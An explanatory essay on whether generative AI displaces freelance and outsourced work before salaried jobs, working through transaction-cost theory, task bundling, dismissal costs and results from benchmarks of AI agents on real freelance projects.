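# Why generative AI may hit freelance and outsourced work before salaried jobs

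## The claim and the terms it depends on

Firms get work done by employing people or by buying the work from self-employed people or other companies. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, firms have also been able to use generative AI for much of their office work. This software produces text, images or computer code on request. Some economists argue that it replaces work bought from outside before it replaces employees.

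A company that makes coffee machines needs a product manual translated into German. A German-speaking employee in its marketing department could do it between other duties. The company could also hire a translator for a fixed sum on a freelance platform, a website such as Upwork, Fiverr or Freelancer.com where clients post jobs, or send the manual to a translation agency. Or the employee could run the manual through an AI model and spend an afternoon correcting the output. If the company chooses the AI model and a freelancer used to translate its manuals, it doesn't post a job next time, and the freelancer loses that income. If the employee used to translate them, she has some free days and the same salary.

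### Who counts as outside the firm

A *freelancer* is a self-employed person whom clients pay per project or per hour, with no employment contract. *Outsourcing* means paying another company, at home or abroad, for work that a firm could have its own staff do. Outsourcing a whole routine function, such as customer service, claims handling or payroll, is usually called *business process outsourcing* (BPO). A *salaried job* is work under an employment contract with the firm that uses the work. A *client firm* is one that buys work from freelancers or outsourcing companies.

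People often confuse outsourcing with *offshoring*, which means having work done in another country. *Offshoring, Reshoring, and the Evolving Geography of Jobs* (Broecke, 2024) distinguishes them by who owns the unit that does the work and where that unit is. A bank that hires a payroll company in its own country has outsourced without offshoring. A bank that hires a call-centre company in Manila has done both. A bank that opens its own back office in Kraków, known as a "captive" office, has offshored without outsourcing. Because the people in that office hold salaried jobs, losing those jobs to AI would not be evidence that AI affects freelance and outsourced work first.

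A self-employed programmer who has worked full time at one client's office for three years is harder to classify. She has no employment contract, so she is a freelancer. But Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) defines employment by control, the right to tell someone when to work, what to do and how to do it. By that test she may effectively be an employee. Coase conceded that nobody can draw an exact line here, and governments still dispute where it falls. Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the International Labour Organisation agreed on its first binding standards for gig workers, aimed largely at platforms that classify their workers as contractors. Both tests matter for the claim about AI. The contract largely determines what it costs the firm to end the arrangement. Control is a clue to the kind of work, since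 someone who takes new instructions every morning is probably not producing one clearly specified thing.

An agency temp is a similar mixture. The agency pays her, so the client firm is buying her labour and can usually stop at short notice, but her tasks may be as varied as those of the employee at the next desk. A call-centre agent in Manila with a permanent contract and a monthly salary has a salaried job in the everyday sense, but her employer sells her work to another firm, so for the client it is bought work. If the client ends the contract, the outsourcing company still employs the staff and faces the usual costs if it lays them off.

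Official categories don't match these distinctions. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Technical Note* defines a class of workers provided by contract firms, but it includes only those who usually work for one customer at that customer's site. This excludes the ordinary staff of an advertising agency or a law firm, and would also exclude those of a translation agency. According to the Bureau, 0.5% of US workers were in this class in July 2023, 0.6% were temp agency workers, and 7.4% were independent contractors in their sole or main job.

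### Why firms employ anyone

Coase asked why firms have employees if prices can coordinate production. A manufacturer could instead hire a translator by the page and a receptionist by the call. His answer was that using the market is costly, because somebody has to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Employment replaces many contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow the employer's directions, within limits, for a certain pay. This is especially useful when the employer cannot say in advance what it will want done.

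Organising work inside the firm has costs too. As a firm grows, managing one more activity gets harder, and managers make more mistakes about where to assign people. So a firm tends to expand until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the open market or organising it in another firm. That point sets the *firm boundary*, the line between the work a firm does with its own employees and the work it buys.

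Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, explains which work firms contract out and which they keep in-house. Simple market contracting works well for generic work, which many suppliers could do and for which each supplier could find many buyers. The advantage shifts to the firm's own hierarchy when the work depends on investments that lose value outside the relationship and when unforeseen changes call for repeated adjustment. These investments can include knowledge as well as machines. A translator who has done the coffee-machine manuals for six years knows the product's vocabulary and which engineer to ring. Twenty people could have bid for the first manual, but nobody else can do the seventh year's as well as she can. Williamson counts this kind of learning by doing as a specific asset. The firm may then prefer a longer contract, or it may hire her. *The Buy-or-Build Decision,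 Revisited* (2026), which applies the theory to software, adds frequency to specificity and uncertainty because how often a transaction recurs also affects the best way to organise it.

On this account, firms mostly leave to the market generic work that they can describe beforehand, which is close to the kind of work current AI models handle well. But firms don't sort work perfectly along these lines. Broecke lists lower labour costs and shortages of skilled staff at home among the main reasons firms send work abroad, and neither implies that the work is simple to describe.

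The theory does not predict which way AI will move the boundary of the firm. Coase saw the same difficulty with the telephone, which made it cheaper both to manage people at a distance and to deal with the market. Whether firms grew or shrank would depend on which cost fell more. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that if AI agents reduce the cost of finding prices, negotiating and enforcing agreements, firms may buy more and do less themselves, which is roughly the opposite of what a freelancer losing work to ChatGPT would expect.

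Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, put the choice into a short formula. Let *F* be the yearly fixed cost of keeping up the ability to do a kind of work in-house, *c* the in-house cost per unit and *p* the outside price per unit. If *p* is higher than *c*, doing the work in-house pays once the yearly volume reaches

*q\** = *F* / (*p* − *c*).

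In an invented example, a firm that writes its own manuals has a fixed cost of $30,000 plus $400 per manual, while an agency charges $1,000 per manual. The break-even point for in-house work is 50 manuals a year. If AI cuts the fixed cost to $6,000 and the in-house cost to $100 per manual, the break-even point drops to about seven, and many firms stop buying from agencies. But if the agency also uses AI and lowers its price to $200, the break-even point rises to 60, and buying is more attractive than it was at the start.

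In that last case, the client firm's boundary hardly moves, but the agency may need far fewer translators. AI can therefore displace outsourced workers through either the client's decision or the supplier's. An AI subscription is also an outside purchase, but of software rather than labour. When the marketing employee does the manual with a model, the firm's own staff do the remaining human work.

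### The argument in steps

The case for expecting bought work to fall first has three premises.

1. Bought work is already separated from other work and specified.
2. Firms can stop buying work more cheaply than they can cut staff.
3. Firms do not spend the saving on other outside work.

Therefore, bought work falls first.

The first two appear almost word for word in *AI's first substitution*, by Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the expense-management company Ramp, which gains from attention to its spending data. Kharazian writes that freelancers come with "No severance. No HR process" and that clients usually hire them for tasks, such as a blog post or a logo, rather than for roles. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* makes similar points in more academic terms. It describes employment contracts as rigid and as covering a mix of tasks (emails, meetings, managing subordinates), while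 jobs on Upwork usually have a clear timeline or well-defined deliverables.

Premise 1 is about *separable tasks*, which a firm can take out of a job without making the remaining tasks harder to do or reducing their quality. A freelancer's task has already been separated and described in a brief, which is similar to a prompt. Premise 2 compares *adjustment costs*, the one-off costs of changing how work is done, such as severance, reorganisation, retraining or contract exit fees. The comparison can hold for a freelancer on a one-week project but fail for a BPO supplier on a five-year contract.

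Premise 3 gets the least attention, but the conclusion depends on it more than it seems to. Suppose the coffee-machine firm stops paying for translation and spends the same money on a freelance video editor. Its total spending on outside work hasn't changed. Kharazian writes that companies are "keeping or re-investing the savings", which leaves open where the reinvested part goes. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) suggests that some clients now look for freelancers who can use AI as one part of a broader project. The premise doesn't have to be exactly true. If firms respend a tenth of the savings on outside work, the total they buy still falls. If they respend nearly all of it, the change is mainly in which freelancers get the money.

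### Three meanings of "before"

"AI replaces bought work before salaried work" can mean that AI affects bought work earlier, that it affects bought work more, or that firms automate the same task sooner when they buy it than when their own staff do it. People confuse these meanings, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

Showing that the effect reaches freelance work earlier requires dated figures of the same type for both kinds of work. If a firm stops commissioning freelance translators and stops hiring staff translators on the same day, new commissions drop to zero at once, but the number of staff translators shrinks only through *attrition*, as people leave and are not replaced, which may take years. A chart of new freelance contracts against payroll headcount would show freelancers hit first, even though the firm made both decisions together. Comparing new contracts with new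 hires is fairer, although it leaves out the protection that existing staff have.

A larger effect means that freelance work falls more than salaried work over the same period, measured in hours or spending. A difference in the mix of occupations can produce this result on its own. Suppose writing and translation make up half of all freelance work and a tenth of salaried work, and AI removes 40% of both kinds of writing and translation work on the same day. Freelance work then falls by 20% and salaried work by 4%. The freelance decline is five times as large, even though it made no difference whether the work was done inside or outside a firm. The mix of occupations can also produce a difference in timing, if AI can translate two years before it can keep accounts.

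Only the same-task meaning concerns the boundary itself. Testing it means holding the task fixed and comparing, say, manuals that freelancers translate with manuals that staff translate, ideally within one firm. Under this meaning, the claim depends less on premise 1 and more on premise 2, because translating a manual is the same task whoever does it. Premise 1 still matters somewhat, because the staff translator may also maintain the glossary and catch the engineers' mistakes, and the firm would have to separate out those duties before a model could take over the translating.

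### How researchers measure the effect

Most studies start with *AI exposure*, an estimate of how much of the work in an occupation or job category AI could do or speed up. Brookings cites one estimate that about 19% of US workers may have over half of their tasks affected by language models. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI and jobs* that exposure measures capture whether automating a task is feasible but ignore the economic, legal and social factors that determine whether and how fast it happens.

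Exposure also doesn't determine whether the effect is good or bad for the worker. AI is a *substitute* for a kind of labour if it lowers demand for that labour, and a *complement* if it raises demand. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers, as an example of a substitute, and autopilot, which makes pilots more valuable, as an example of a complement. AI could be either for translators. If cheap drafts lead the coffee-machine firm to publish in twelve languages instead of two, it might need more hours of human checking than it ever paid for in human translation.

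To find out which has happened, researchers often use *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. Suppose that before ChatGPT's release a platform carried 100 job posts a week in exposed categories such as translation, and 100 in less exposed ones. A year later, the exposed categories have 70 and the others 90. The drop of 10 in the less exposed categories suggests that something other than AI, perhaps a slower economy, also reduced posts. Subtracting it from the drop of 30 in the exposed categories gives an estimated AI effect of 20 fewer posts a week.

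That number is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. If translation posts were already falling and would have reached 80 anyway, the true effect is minus 10. Zhang and colleagues show one way to deal with this problem in a study of US federal courts. They compared people who represent themselves in ordinary civil cases with prisoners who file petitions, and found that by fiscal 2025 self-representation had risen by 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases. The difference shrank to 5.7 points after they adjusted for a trend that predated generative AI.

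AI can also affect the comparison group, which makes premise 3 a measurement problem too. If clients who save on translation spend the money on video editing, and video editing is among the less exposed categories, AI is keeping posts in that group higher than they would otherwise be. Suppose the group would have fallen to 85 without the extra money. Then AI's real effect on the exposed posts is minus 15, and the method overstates it.

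Comparing exposed freelance posts with other freelance posts shows AI's effect on freelancers but not on employees. Brookings warns that its freelance results may not capture traditional employment. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens applies the method to firms' payments to freelance marketplaces and AI companies, which adds data on the client firms but not on their payrolls. Testing the same-task meaning of the claim would require one calculation for freelancers and another for employees. Suppose vacancies for salaried translators and similar staff fell from 100 to 85 while other vacancies fell from 100 to 95, giving an estimate of minus 10. If the estimate for freelancers in the same occupations were minus 20, the firm boundary might explain the 10-point gap.

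## Is work bought from outside easier to automate?

The coffee-machine company can just ask its German-speaking employee to "sort out the German manual". She knows which manual, who will read it and which engineer to ask when the English is unclear. A freelancer who has never heard of the company can't quote a price from that request. The company has to send her the source file, ask for a print-ready German version by 1 June, agree a fee and settle what counts as finished, which might include using the existing glossary and making one round of corrections.

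The company now has a written description of the inputs, the output, the price and the standard the work must meet. An AI model needs much the same information, apart from the price, so the company could give it the brief with few changes. Before trying a model on the employee's work, someone would have to find out what she does and write it down.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used freelance briefs as instructions in this way. They built a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Each project in it has a brief, a folder of input files and the work a professional delivered. They gave the brief and files to AI agents, which are AI models that can run software and create files as well as answer questions.

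But briefs leave things out. The freelancers who sold their old projects to Mazeika and colleagues also supplied the briefs, and the researchers asked them for missing material, so these briefs were probably more complete than an average job post. Written acceptance criteria also miss some of what clients care about. The researchers first tried scoring each project with a checklist and found that work could meet the items and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. A good freelancer fills such gaps from experience or by asking the client.

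Some work can be bought with hardly any description. Clients on Upwork can pay by the hour instead of by the project, and an hourly contract lets the client decide week by week what it wants done. That is close to what Coase called employment. Premise 1 fits fixed-price projects much better than hourly contracts.

### Weak and strong bundles

Describing a task well does little to help automate it if the task can't be separated from the rest of the job. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model a job with two tasks. AI can either help the worker with one task or do that task on its own while the worker does the other. The outcome depends on how costly it is to separate the tasks. In a weak bundle, where the cost is low, AI takes over the task and the job narrows. Demand for labour then falls if customers don't buy much more of the product as it gets cheaper. In a strong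 bundle, firms can't reassign the task, so the worker keeps both tasks and AI makes her better at her job.

In a 2026 talk at Princeton, Garicano named three things that can hold a bundle of tasks together: the need to synchronise actions, knowledge that spills over from one task to another, and results that can only be measured jointly. All three apply to an in-house localisation manager who adapts the coffee machines' texts to each market. When the engineers rename a button, she has to change the manual, the display and the website on the same day. While translating a safety warning, she may notice that the English original is wrong. Her boss judges her by whether German customers can use the machine, which depends on the terminology, the translation and the layout together.

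The freelance translator receives a file and returns a file. If the company gives the translating to a model, it has to rearrange the manager's job, but it can stop sending files to the freelancer without rearranging anything. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that bundling can protect the more expert job while automation eliminates the less expert role that used to include the automated task. In this case, the manager stays and checks the model's German, and the freelancer gets no more work from the company.

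Both freelance and salaried work can be strongly or weakly bundled, though. A freelance lawyer who drafts an agreement, negotiates it and advises the client on whether to sign sells a strong bundle, while a salaried employee who transcribes recordings all day barely has a bundle. There is some reason to expect weaker bundles in bought work, since a firm would have had trouble buying a task it couldn't separate. But the typical freelance project includes more than one task. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, OpenAI and Upwork researchers counted an average of about 3.2 distinct tasks in each Upwork job post that didn't involve AI, and slightly more in posts that did.

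### What exposure scores miss

The usual measures of AI exposure don't account for how tasks are bundled into jobs. The economist Alex Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that an exposure index typically adds up the share of a job's tasks that AI can do and treats the effect on the job as proportional to that share. This assumes that automating one task doesn't change the value of the others, which Imas argues is almost certainly wrong for most jobs.

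Imas uses a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which the output of a job, *Q*, is the product of the quality of each of its *n* tasks:

*Q* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*

One badly done task lowers the value of all the others, as a single faulty seal, the O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the quality of a task is proportional to the hours the worker spends on it. Suppose the localisation manager spends eight hours a week on each of five tasks. If AI takes over the translating, she can spend ten hours on each of the other four. Each gets 1.25 times as good, and because the qualities are multiplied together, the four tasks' combined contribution rises by a factor of 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. Her total output therefore rises even if the AI translates only half as well as she did. An exposure index would count her job as one-fifth automatable, but in the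 model she has become more productive and may well earn more.

That doesn't guarantee more jobs, because a company that needs only a fixed amount of localisation can get by with fewer managers. But a freelancer whose only task is translating has no other work to fill the hours that AI saves, and her client stops paying her once it no longer needs a person to translate.

The number of tasks also affects whether automation is worthwhile for a firm. Imas gives the example of a $10 million investment that automates one task. The firm saves the whole wage if that is the last task that still needs a person, but it still has to employ someone if 19 others remain. A fixed-price freelance project resembles the first case, at a much smaller scale, because the client can stop paying a freelancer once AI can do the few tasks in the brief. This is probably the best theoretical argument for premise 1,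 but it depends on AI being able to do all of those tasks, or on the client being willing to do the rest.

### Do firms split jobs up before automating them?

Firms may buy work from outside because it is already separable, as argued so far, but outsourcing could also make the work separable. Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025), an essay from a progressive American policy organisation, describes a phase of "pre-automation", a term associated with the sociologist Janet Vertesi and her co-authors, in which companies first turn stable jobs into outsourced piecework and then work out how to automate the pieces. Taxi drivers become Uber drivers, and self-driving cars may then replace them. Postal couriers become contract delivery workers for Amazon, and drones may then replace them.

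If this account is right, salaried jobs would be at an earlier stage of the same process as contractors' work, and would be safe only until the firm had finished dividing them into separate tasks. Comparing today's freelancers with today's employees would therefore understate the risk to employees.

The essay's evidence is suggestive at best. The replacement of Uber drivers and couriers is a forecast. The essay also reports that the share of tech job listings for contract workers tripled in 2022 and that contractors were the first to be laid off in May 2025, reportedly because of generative AI. But ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022, so companies can hardly have hired most of those contractors to prepare for it. They may have wanted cheaper or more flexible labour. Whatever the motive, splitting up the work could have made it easier to automate later.

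Firms can also automate a separable task that their own employees do, without outsourcing it first. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on the regular work of their employer, the research organisation Epoch AI. They left out making basic charts because Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 usually got them right at the first attempt. Epoch has already handed part of its chart-making over to AI.

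On the remaining tasks, the leading models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee, and Hong and colleagues say that all of this work would have been rejected or sent back for revision. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. This supports the idea that clear specification helps, although one small organisation is thin evidence. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including newer ones, met the employee standard.

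*Patchwork Nation* also raises a good objection to premise 1. Breaking a job into contracts and gigs makes it look like a set of interchangeable tasks, and people who design automated systems may assume the work is simple because its pay and status are low. Their systems then fail on the parts that nobody wrote down, and workers have to step in. Airport janitors, for example, mop up the water that floor-cleaning robots spill. Similarly, a translation agency's price list may show only a rate per word, even if a translator spent an evening working out what "purge valve" meant on a particular machine.

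### Offshorable work and automatable work

The economist Alan Blinder asked a similar question about offshoring in 2006. He argued that the easiest jobs to offshore were those whose output could be delivered electronically with little loss of quality, however much education they required. Generative AI also takes in and puts out digital files, but a list of such jobs is not necessarily a list of jobs that AI can do.

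Every project in the Remote Labor Index passes Blinder's test, because a remote worker can deliver it over the internet. Yet the best agent that Mazeika and colleagues tested in 2025 completed only 2.5% of the projects acceptably. Offshoring gives the work to another person, who can use the same design software, notice a missing page and ask what the client meant by "modern". Hospitals can send scans abroad for reading, but radiology is hiring at record levels. Garicano classes it as a strong bundle because the job also involves talking to patients, consulting with surgeons and deciding hard cases.

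Jobs that can't be offshored may still be at risk from automation. Imas considers long-haul truck drivers more at risk than management consultants, because the job consists of a few core tasks and companies already run autonomous trucks on some routes. But generative AI works through files and screens, so the work it can automate is usually work that could also be offshored. Knowing that a job can be offshored still doesn't tell us much about whether a model can finish the work.

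### Tests on real freelance projects

Several groups have tested AI on freelance work. An early benchmark, SWE-Lancer, used real freelance software jobs worth $1 million in total. Mazeika and colleagues object that such benchmarks concentrate on software, research and writing, where models already do relatively well, while freelance work is much more varied. Their own 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

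For each project, three evaluators compared the AI's work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. In October 2025 an agent called Manus ranked first, with 2.5% of its projects accepted, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had 1.7% accepted. Many failures were crude, such as corrupt files or eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Evaluators marked 46% of the deliverables as poor quality and 36% as incomplete.

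The best score on the index has since risen from one project in forty to two in five, in 13 months. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that developed the index with the data company Scale AI, reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. The latest figures are from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model released in November 2026. Fable 5.2 scores 41.3%, about twice the scores of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

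Early agents failed partly because they lacked tools, and researchers have since fixed much of that. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised its work. It capped spending for Fable 5 at $150 per project. The median project had cost $200 when a human did it, so even a successful agent did not always save much money.

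The effect of missing context is harder to assess because Mazeika and colleagues excluded much of the work that depends on context. They left out projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. So the index probably overstates the share of all freelance work that agents can do. But they also excluded back-end software development, much of which AI does well, because evaluators couldn't easily check it on their web platform.

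People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes Upwork's own tests, which used a more favourable selection of jobs. The company took 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed to the client's satisfaction, all with a fixed price, a single milestone and a clearly defined scope. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job, which counted as complete only if the work met every criterion they had marked as critical or important. Working alone, a Claude model completed 39.8% of the jobs, Gemini 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. After one round of expert feedback, the figures rose to 51.2%, 32.3% and 33.5%. Upwork didn't test a retry without feedback, so some of that gain may have come from having a second attempt.

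These agents date from 2025 and had no web search or other extra tools, so the scores are out of date. The selection of jobs matters more for premise 1. Upwork excluded open-ended and complex work because agents had no reasonable chance of completing it, and said such work makes up the vast majority of jobs on its platform. Some of that work may be well specified but too difficult for the agents. Still, Upwork had to search for self-contained, clearly described jobs, which makes it hard to argue that freelance work in general is like that.

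Administrative support came last on average in these tests, with two of the models completing only 6% of the jobs. People Managing People concludes that work can be simple to describe but hard to verify. That may be true, but the low scores may also reflect the agents' inability to search the web, since one published example required finding marketing contacts at a list of app companies.

Checking the work is still a problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, but the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans accepted 6.3%. In one project, the agent had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was a crude, untextured shape. A client who replaces a freelancer with an agent still needs someone to open the files and check the work.

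Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and similar benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not imply that AI can take over whole digital professions. This is a good reason not to read 41.3% as the share of office jobs at risk. It is less reassuring for freelancers, because clients often pay them only for a self-contained project.

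### How freelancers can lose work that agents can't finish

Job posts for writing fell within two years of ChatGPT's release, even though no agent at the time could finish more than a few percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Clients can buy less work without having an agent that can complete a project.

The client can do part of the work with a chatbot. Suppose a café owner would have paid a freelancer $600 for a website, including $200 for the text. She drafts the text with ChatGPT and posts a $400 job for the rest. Freelancers have lost a third of the money, even though an agent that attempted the whole website might have failed. If she would have hired someone separately for the text, she never posts that job. The OpenAI and Upwork researchers found that content writing made up 14.5% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations, compared with about 1.3% of Upwork job posts, and suggest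 that people use ChatGPT for blog posts and product descriptions that they would otherwise commission. The client also gives the chatbot the feedback that Upwork had to hire experts to provide, although she may be worse at it.

The café owner can also accept a lower standard. The Remote Labor Index counts a deliverable as a failure if it is clearly worse than the professional's, whatever it cost. A client cares about the difference between what the work is worth to her and what she pays. Say a professional voice-over for a short video is worth $260 to the café owner and costs $200, while a slightly robotic AI version is worth $100 and costs $5. The professional leaves her $60 better off and the AI leaves her $95 better off, so she picks the AI, even though she would not have paid $200 for its voice-over.

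The July results for the index don't support the idea that small jobs are easier for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects took professionals longer. Models could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. If small jobs are more vulnerable, it is more likely because a mistake costs the client less and because a client can judge a logo or a product description by looking at it. In Upwork's economic modelling, as People Managing People summarises it, agents working alone likewise make sense for low-value tasks where failure costs little, and people make sense for high-value work where a bad result would cost more than the automation saves.

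### Which bought work fits the premise

Premise 1 holds best for fixed-price jobs where the client supplies everything needed, receives one finished item and can tell whether it is good enough. Examples include product descriptions, simple logos, basic charts and a first translation of a manual. Some audio jobs also qualify, such as separating a singer from the backing track, which agents could already do as well as professionals in 2025.

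Architectural drawings, animation and product design are often just as separate from the client's other work, and the briefs can be just as detailed. This work fits the premise, but less of it has been automated so far because the agents' output was not good enough or was expensive to check. The jump to 41.3% suggests that this may soon change.

The premise fits poorly when the client is buying someone's availability or accumulated knowledge, as with agency temps, freelancers on open-ended hourly contracts, tutors and project managers. The same is true of a translator who has worked on a company's manuals for six years and knows which engineer to call. Her latest contract may read exactly like her first, but it now describes a much smaller part of what the company gets from her.

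Business process outsourcing falls between freelance and salaried work. A contract for customer service may specify the number of calls, the opening hours and how fast agents must answer, but not how to handle unusual cases, such as a coffee machine that has flooded a customer's kitchen. The outsourcing company usually has the scripts, the call records and the supervisors who know the exceptions, so it can automate the work more easily than the client could by taking it back in-house.

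## Why firms can stop buying work sooner than they can cut staff

Once an AI model translates the coffee-machine company's manuals well enough, the company can stop sending them to a freelancer. If an employee translated them full time, the company has to find her other work, dismiss her or wait for her to leave. According to premise 2, this difference is why bought work falls first. The idea is much older than generative AI. Economists developed part of it to explain why European firms hired and fired so little in the 1980s.

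### What it costs to cut a job

The most visible obstacle to cutting staff is dismissal law. A chapter of *Adjustment Costs and Dynamic Factor Demands* (Bertola, 1988), written with Samuel Bentolila, describes the rules in Europe's large economies. An employer cutting jobs had to notify the workers, their representatives and the government. It also had to consult the representatives and pay severance, and the workers could appeal to a labour court. Notice and severance usually grew with length of service, and mass dismissals took longer. The burden was lightest in the United Kingdom and heaviest in Italy. Very small firms were normally exempt, and new, part-time and fixed-term staff often had no protection.

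The details have since changed, but a client that stops commissioning a freelancer still faces none of this. American employers usually owe no severance unless they have agreed to pay it, so this part of premise 2 is much weaker in the United States.

Reorganising staff is disruptive everywhere. Suppose three employees each spend a third of their time translating, and AI takes over all of that work. The company now has two jobs' worth of work for three people. To save a salary, it has to let one of them go, give her remaining duties to the other two and accept some mistakes while they learn. A company that buys its translations can stop ordering them without any of this disruption.

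A firm also loses knowledge when a worker leaves. Bussewitz (2026) reports in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...* that Ford said in June 2026 it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools fell short. But the size of this loss depends on what the worker knows, whether she is an employee or a freelancer. It gives some protection to a freelancer who has translated the same company's manuals for six years, but almost none to an employee who started last month.

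Dismissals can also turn the remaining staff against the project. Lindbeck and Snower (2000), in *Insiders versus Outsiders*, divide workers into insiders, who already have jobs, and outsiders, who would do those jobs for less. Firms keep the insiders because replacing them is costly. A firm has to find and train someone new, and insiders add to the cost by pressing for severance and seniority rules or by refusing to cooperate with newcomers who undercut them. Lindbeck and Snower wrote about human newcomers, but staff can be just as unhelpful to software. Employees who know where the model's German goes wrong have little reason to point it out if they expect to be dismissed next. A freelancer who loses a client can do much less damage, because she rarely knows the client's other suppliers.

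This protection lets insiders push up their wages, but higher wages increase what a firm can save by replacing them.

Managers may resist job cuts too, if their pay or rank depends on how many people they manage. Dropping a freelancer usually shrinks the budget but not the team. It is hard to tell how much this matters. A manager who hired contractors to get round a hiring freeze may need them as much as she needs her staff, and senior executives may even want to be seen cutting jobs. Bussewitz lists Microsoft, Barclays and the supermarket chain Kroger among the companies that announced AI-related cuts in 2026, and notes that companies have shed some positions to free up money for AI.

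If the AI then disappoints, the company may want the person back. *AI Rebounding* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a survey of 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK for SHL, a company that sells recruitment tests. Among workers whose employers had replaced them with AI and then asked them to return, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise. They may not get one. The research firm Forrester expects companies to reverse half of their AI layoffs, but by hiring offshore or at lower wages, according to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026). An employer that did this might reduce its wage bill even though the AI had failed. If it used an outside supplier, it would also have turned salaried jobs into bought work.

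### A worked example

In an invented example, a full-time translator costs a company $60,000 a year. An AI model would cost $10,000 to set up and $15,000 a year to use, including the cost of having someone check its output. There is a one-in-three chance that the model fails at once and the company has to take the translator back. That failure rate is not outlandish, since TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision.

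If the AI works, the company saves $45,000 a year. With a two-in-three chance of success, the expected saving is $30,000 a year. Over *T* years, the expected gain is

30,000 × *T* − 10,000 − *D* − *R*/3,

where *D* is the cost of dismissing the worker and *R* the cost of taking her back.

For a freelancer, *D* and *R* are zero. The company expects to gain $20,000 in the first year and recovers the set-up cost in four months. For an employee, let *D* be $40,000, to cover severance, notice and reorganisation, and let *R* be $20,000. The company now expects to lose about $26,700 in the first year and breaks even only after 1.9 years. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

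| Case | Expected result after one year | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer | +$20,000 | 4 months |
| Employee | −$26,700 | 1.9 years |
| Employee, taking her back costs nothing | −$20,000 | 1.7 years |
| Employee, AI certain to work | −$5,000 | 1.1 years |
| Employee, dismissal costs $10,000 | +$3,300 | 11 months |
| Employee, company tests the AI before dismissing her | −$6,700 | 1.2 years |
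| Employee has already resigned | +$33,300 | immediately |
| Freelancer who charges $25,000 a year | −$3,300 | 1.5 years |

The dismissal cost accounts for $40,000 of the $46,700 difference between the freelancer and the employee. If it were below about $13,300, or less than three months of the employee's cost, dismissing her would save the company money within a year. Many American employers could probably dismiss her for less than that. At the original dismissal cost, the company would lose money in the first year even if the AI were certain to work.

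How far ahead the company looks determines whether the difference changes its decision. Over three years, it can expect to gain $33,300 by dismissing the employee. A company that plans to sell coffee machines for another decade would dismiss them, unless it judges projects by this year's budget or expects a better option later.

The example also assumes that the company dismisses the employee before it knows whether the AI works. If failure showed at once, the company could keep her during a trial and pay the $40,000 only if the trial succeeded, which would improve the expected result by $20,000. In practice, problems may take months to appear, and a long trial is expensive because the company pays for both the employee and the AI.

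The freelancer may also cost less than the employee, which would weaken the case for replacing her first. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), which includes early evidence from freelancers in Kenya, argues that low pay delays automation because the gain doesn't cover the initial cost and the risk of errors. If a freelancer in Nairobi does the job for $25,000 a year, replacing her saves at most $10,000 a year, and the company needs a year and a half to break even. If she charges less than about $23,000, the company takes longer to break even on replacing her than on replacing the employee. So even if she is easier to drop (premise 2), the company may have less reason to drop her.

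### Why uncertainty makes firms wait

Bertola's chapter with Bentolila gives a more general account of when a firm should hire and fire. If neither cost anything, a firm would employ people up to the point where the last worker brought in exactly her wage. If they do cost something, the firm compares *V*, the present value of what a worker will bring in, with *W*, the present value of her wages. With a hiring cost *H* and a firing cost *F*, it should

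hire when *V* reaches *W* + *H*, and dismiss when *V* falls to *W* − *F*.

Bertola calls the range between these points a "corridor", in which the firm neither hires nor fires. An employee whose work has become worth somewhat less than her wage keeps her job as long as the value of her work stays within that range. For a freelancer on short projects, both costs are small and the corridor is narrow, so a modest fall in the value of her work is enough for the client to stop hiring her.

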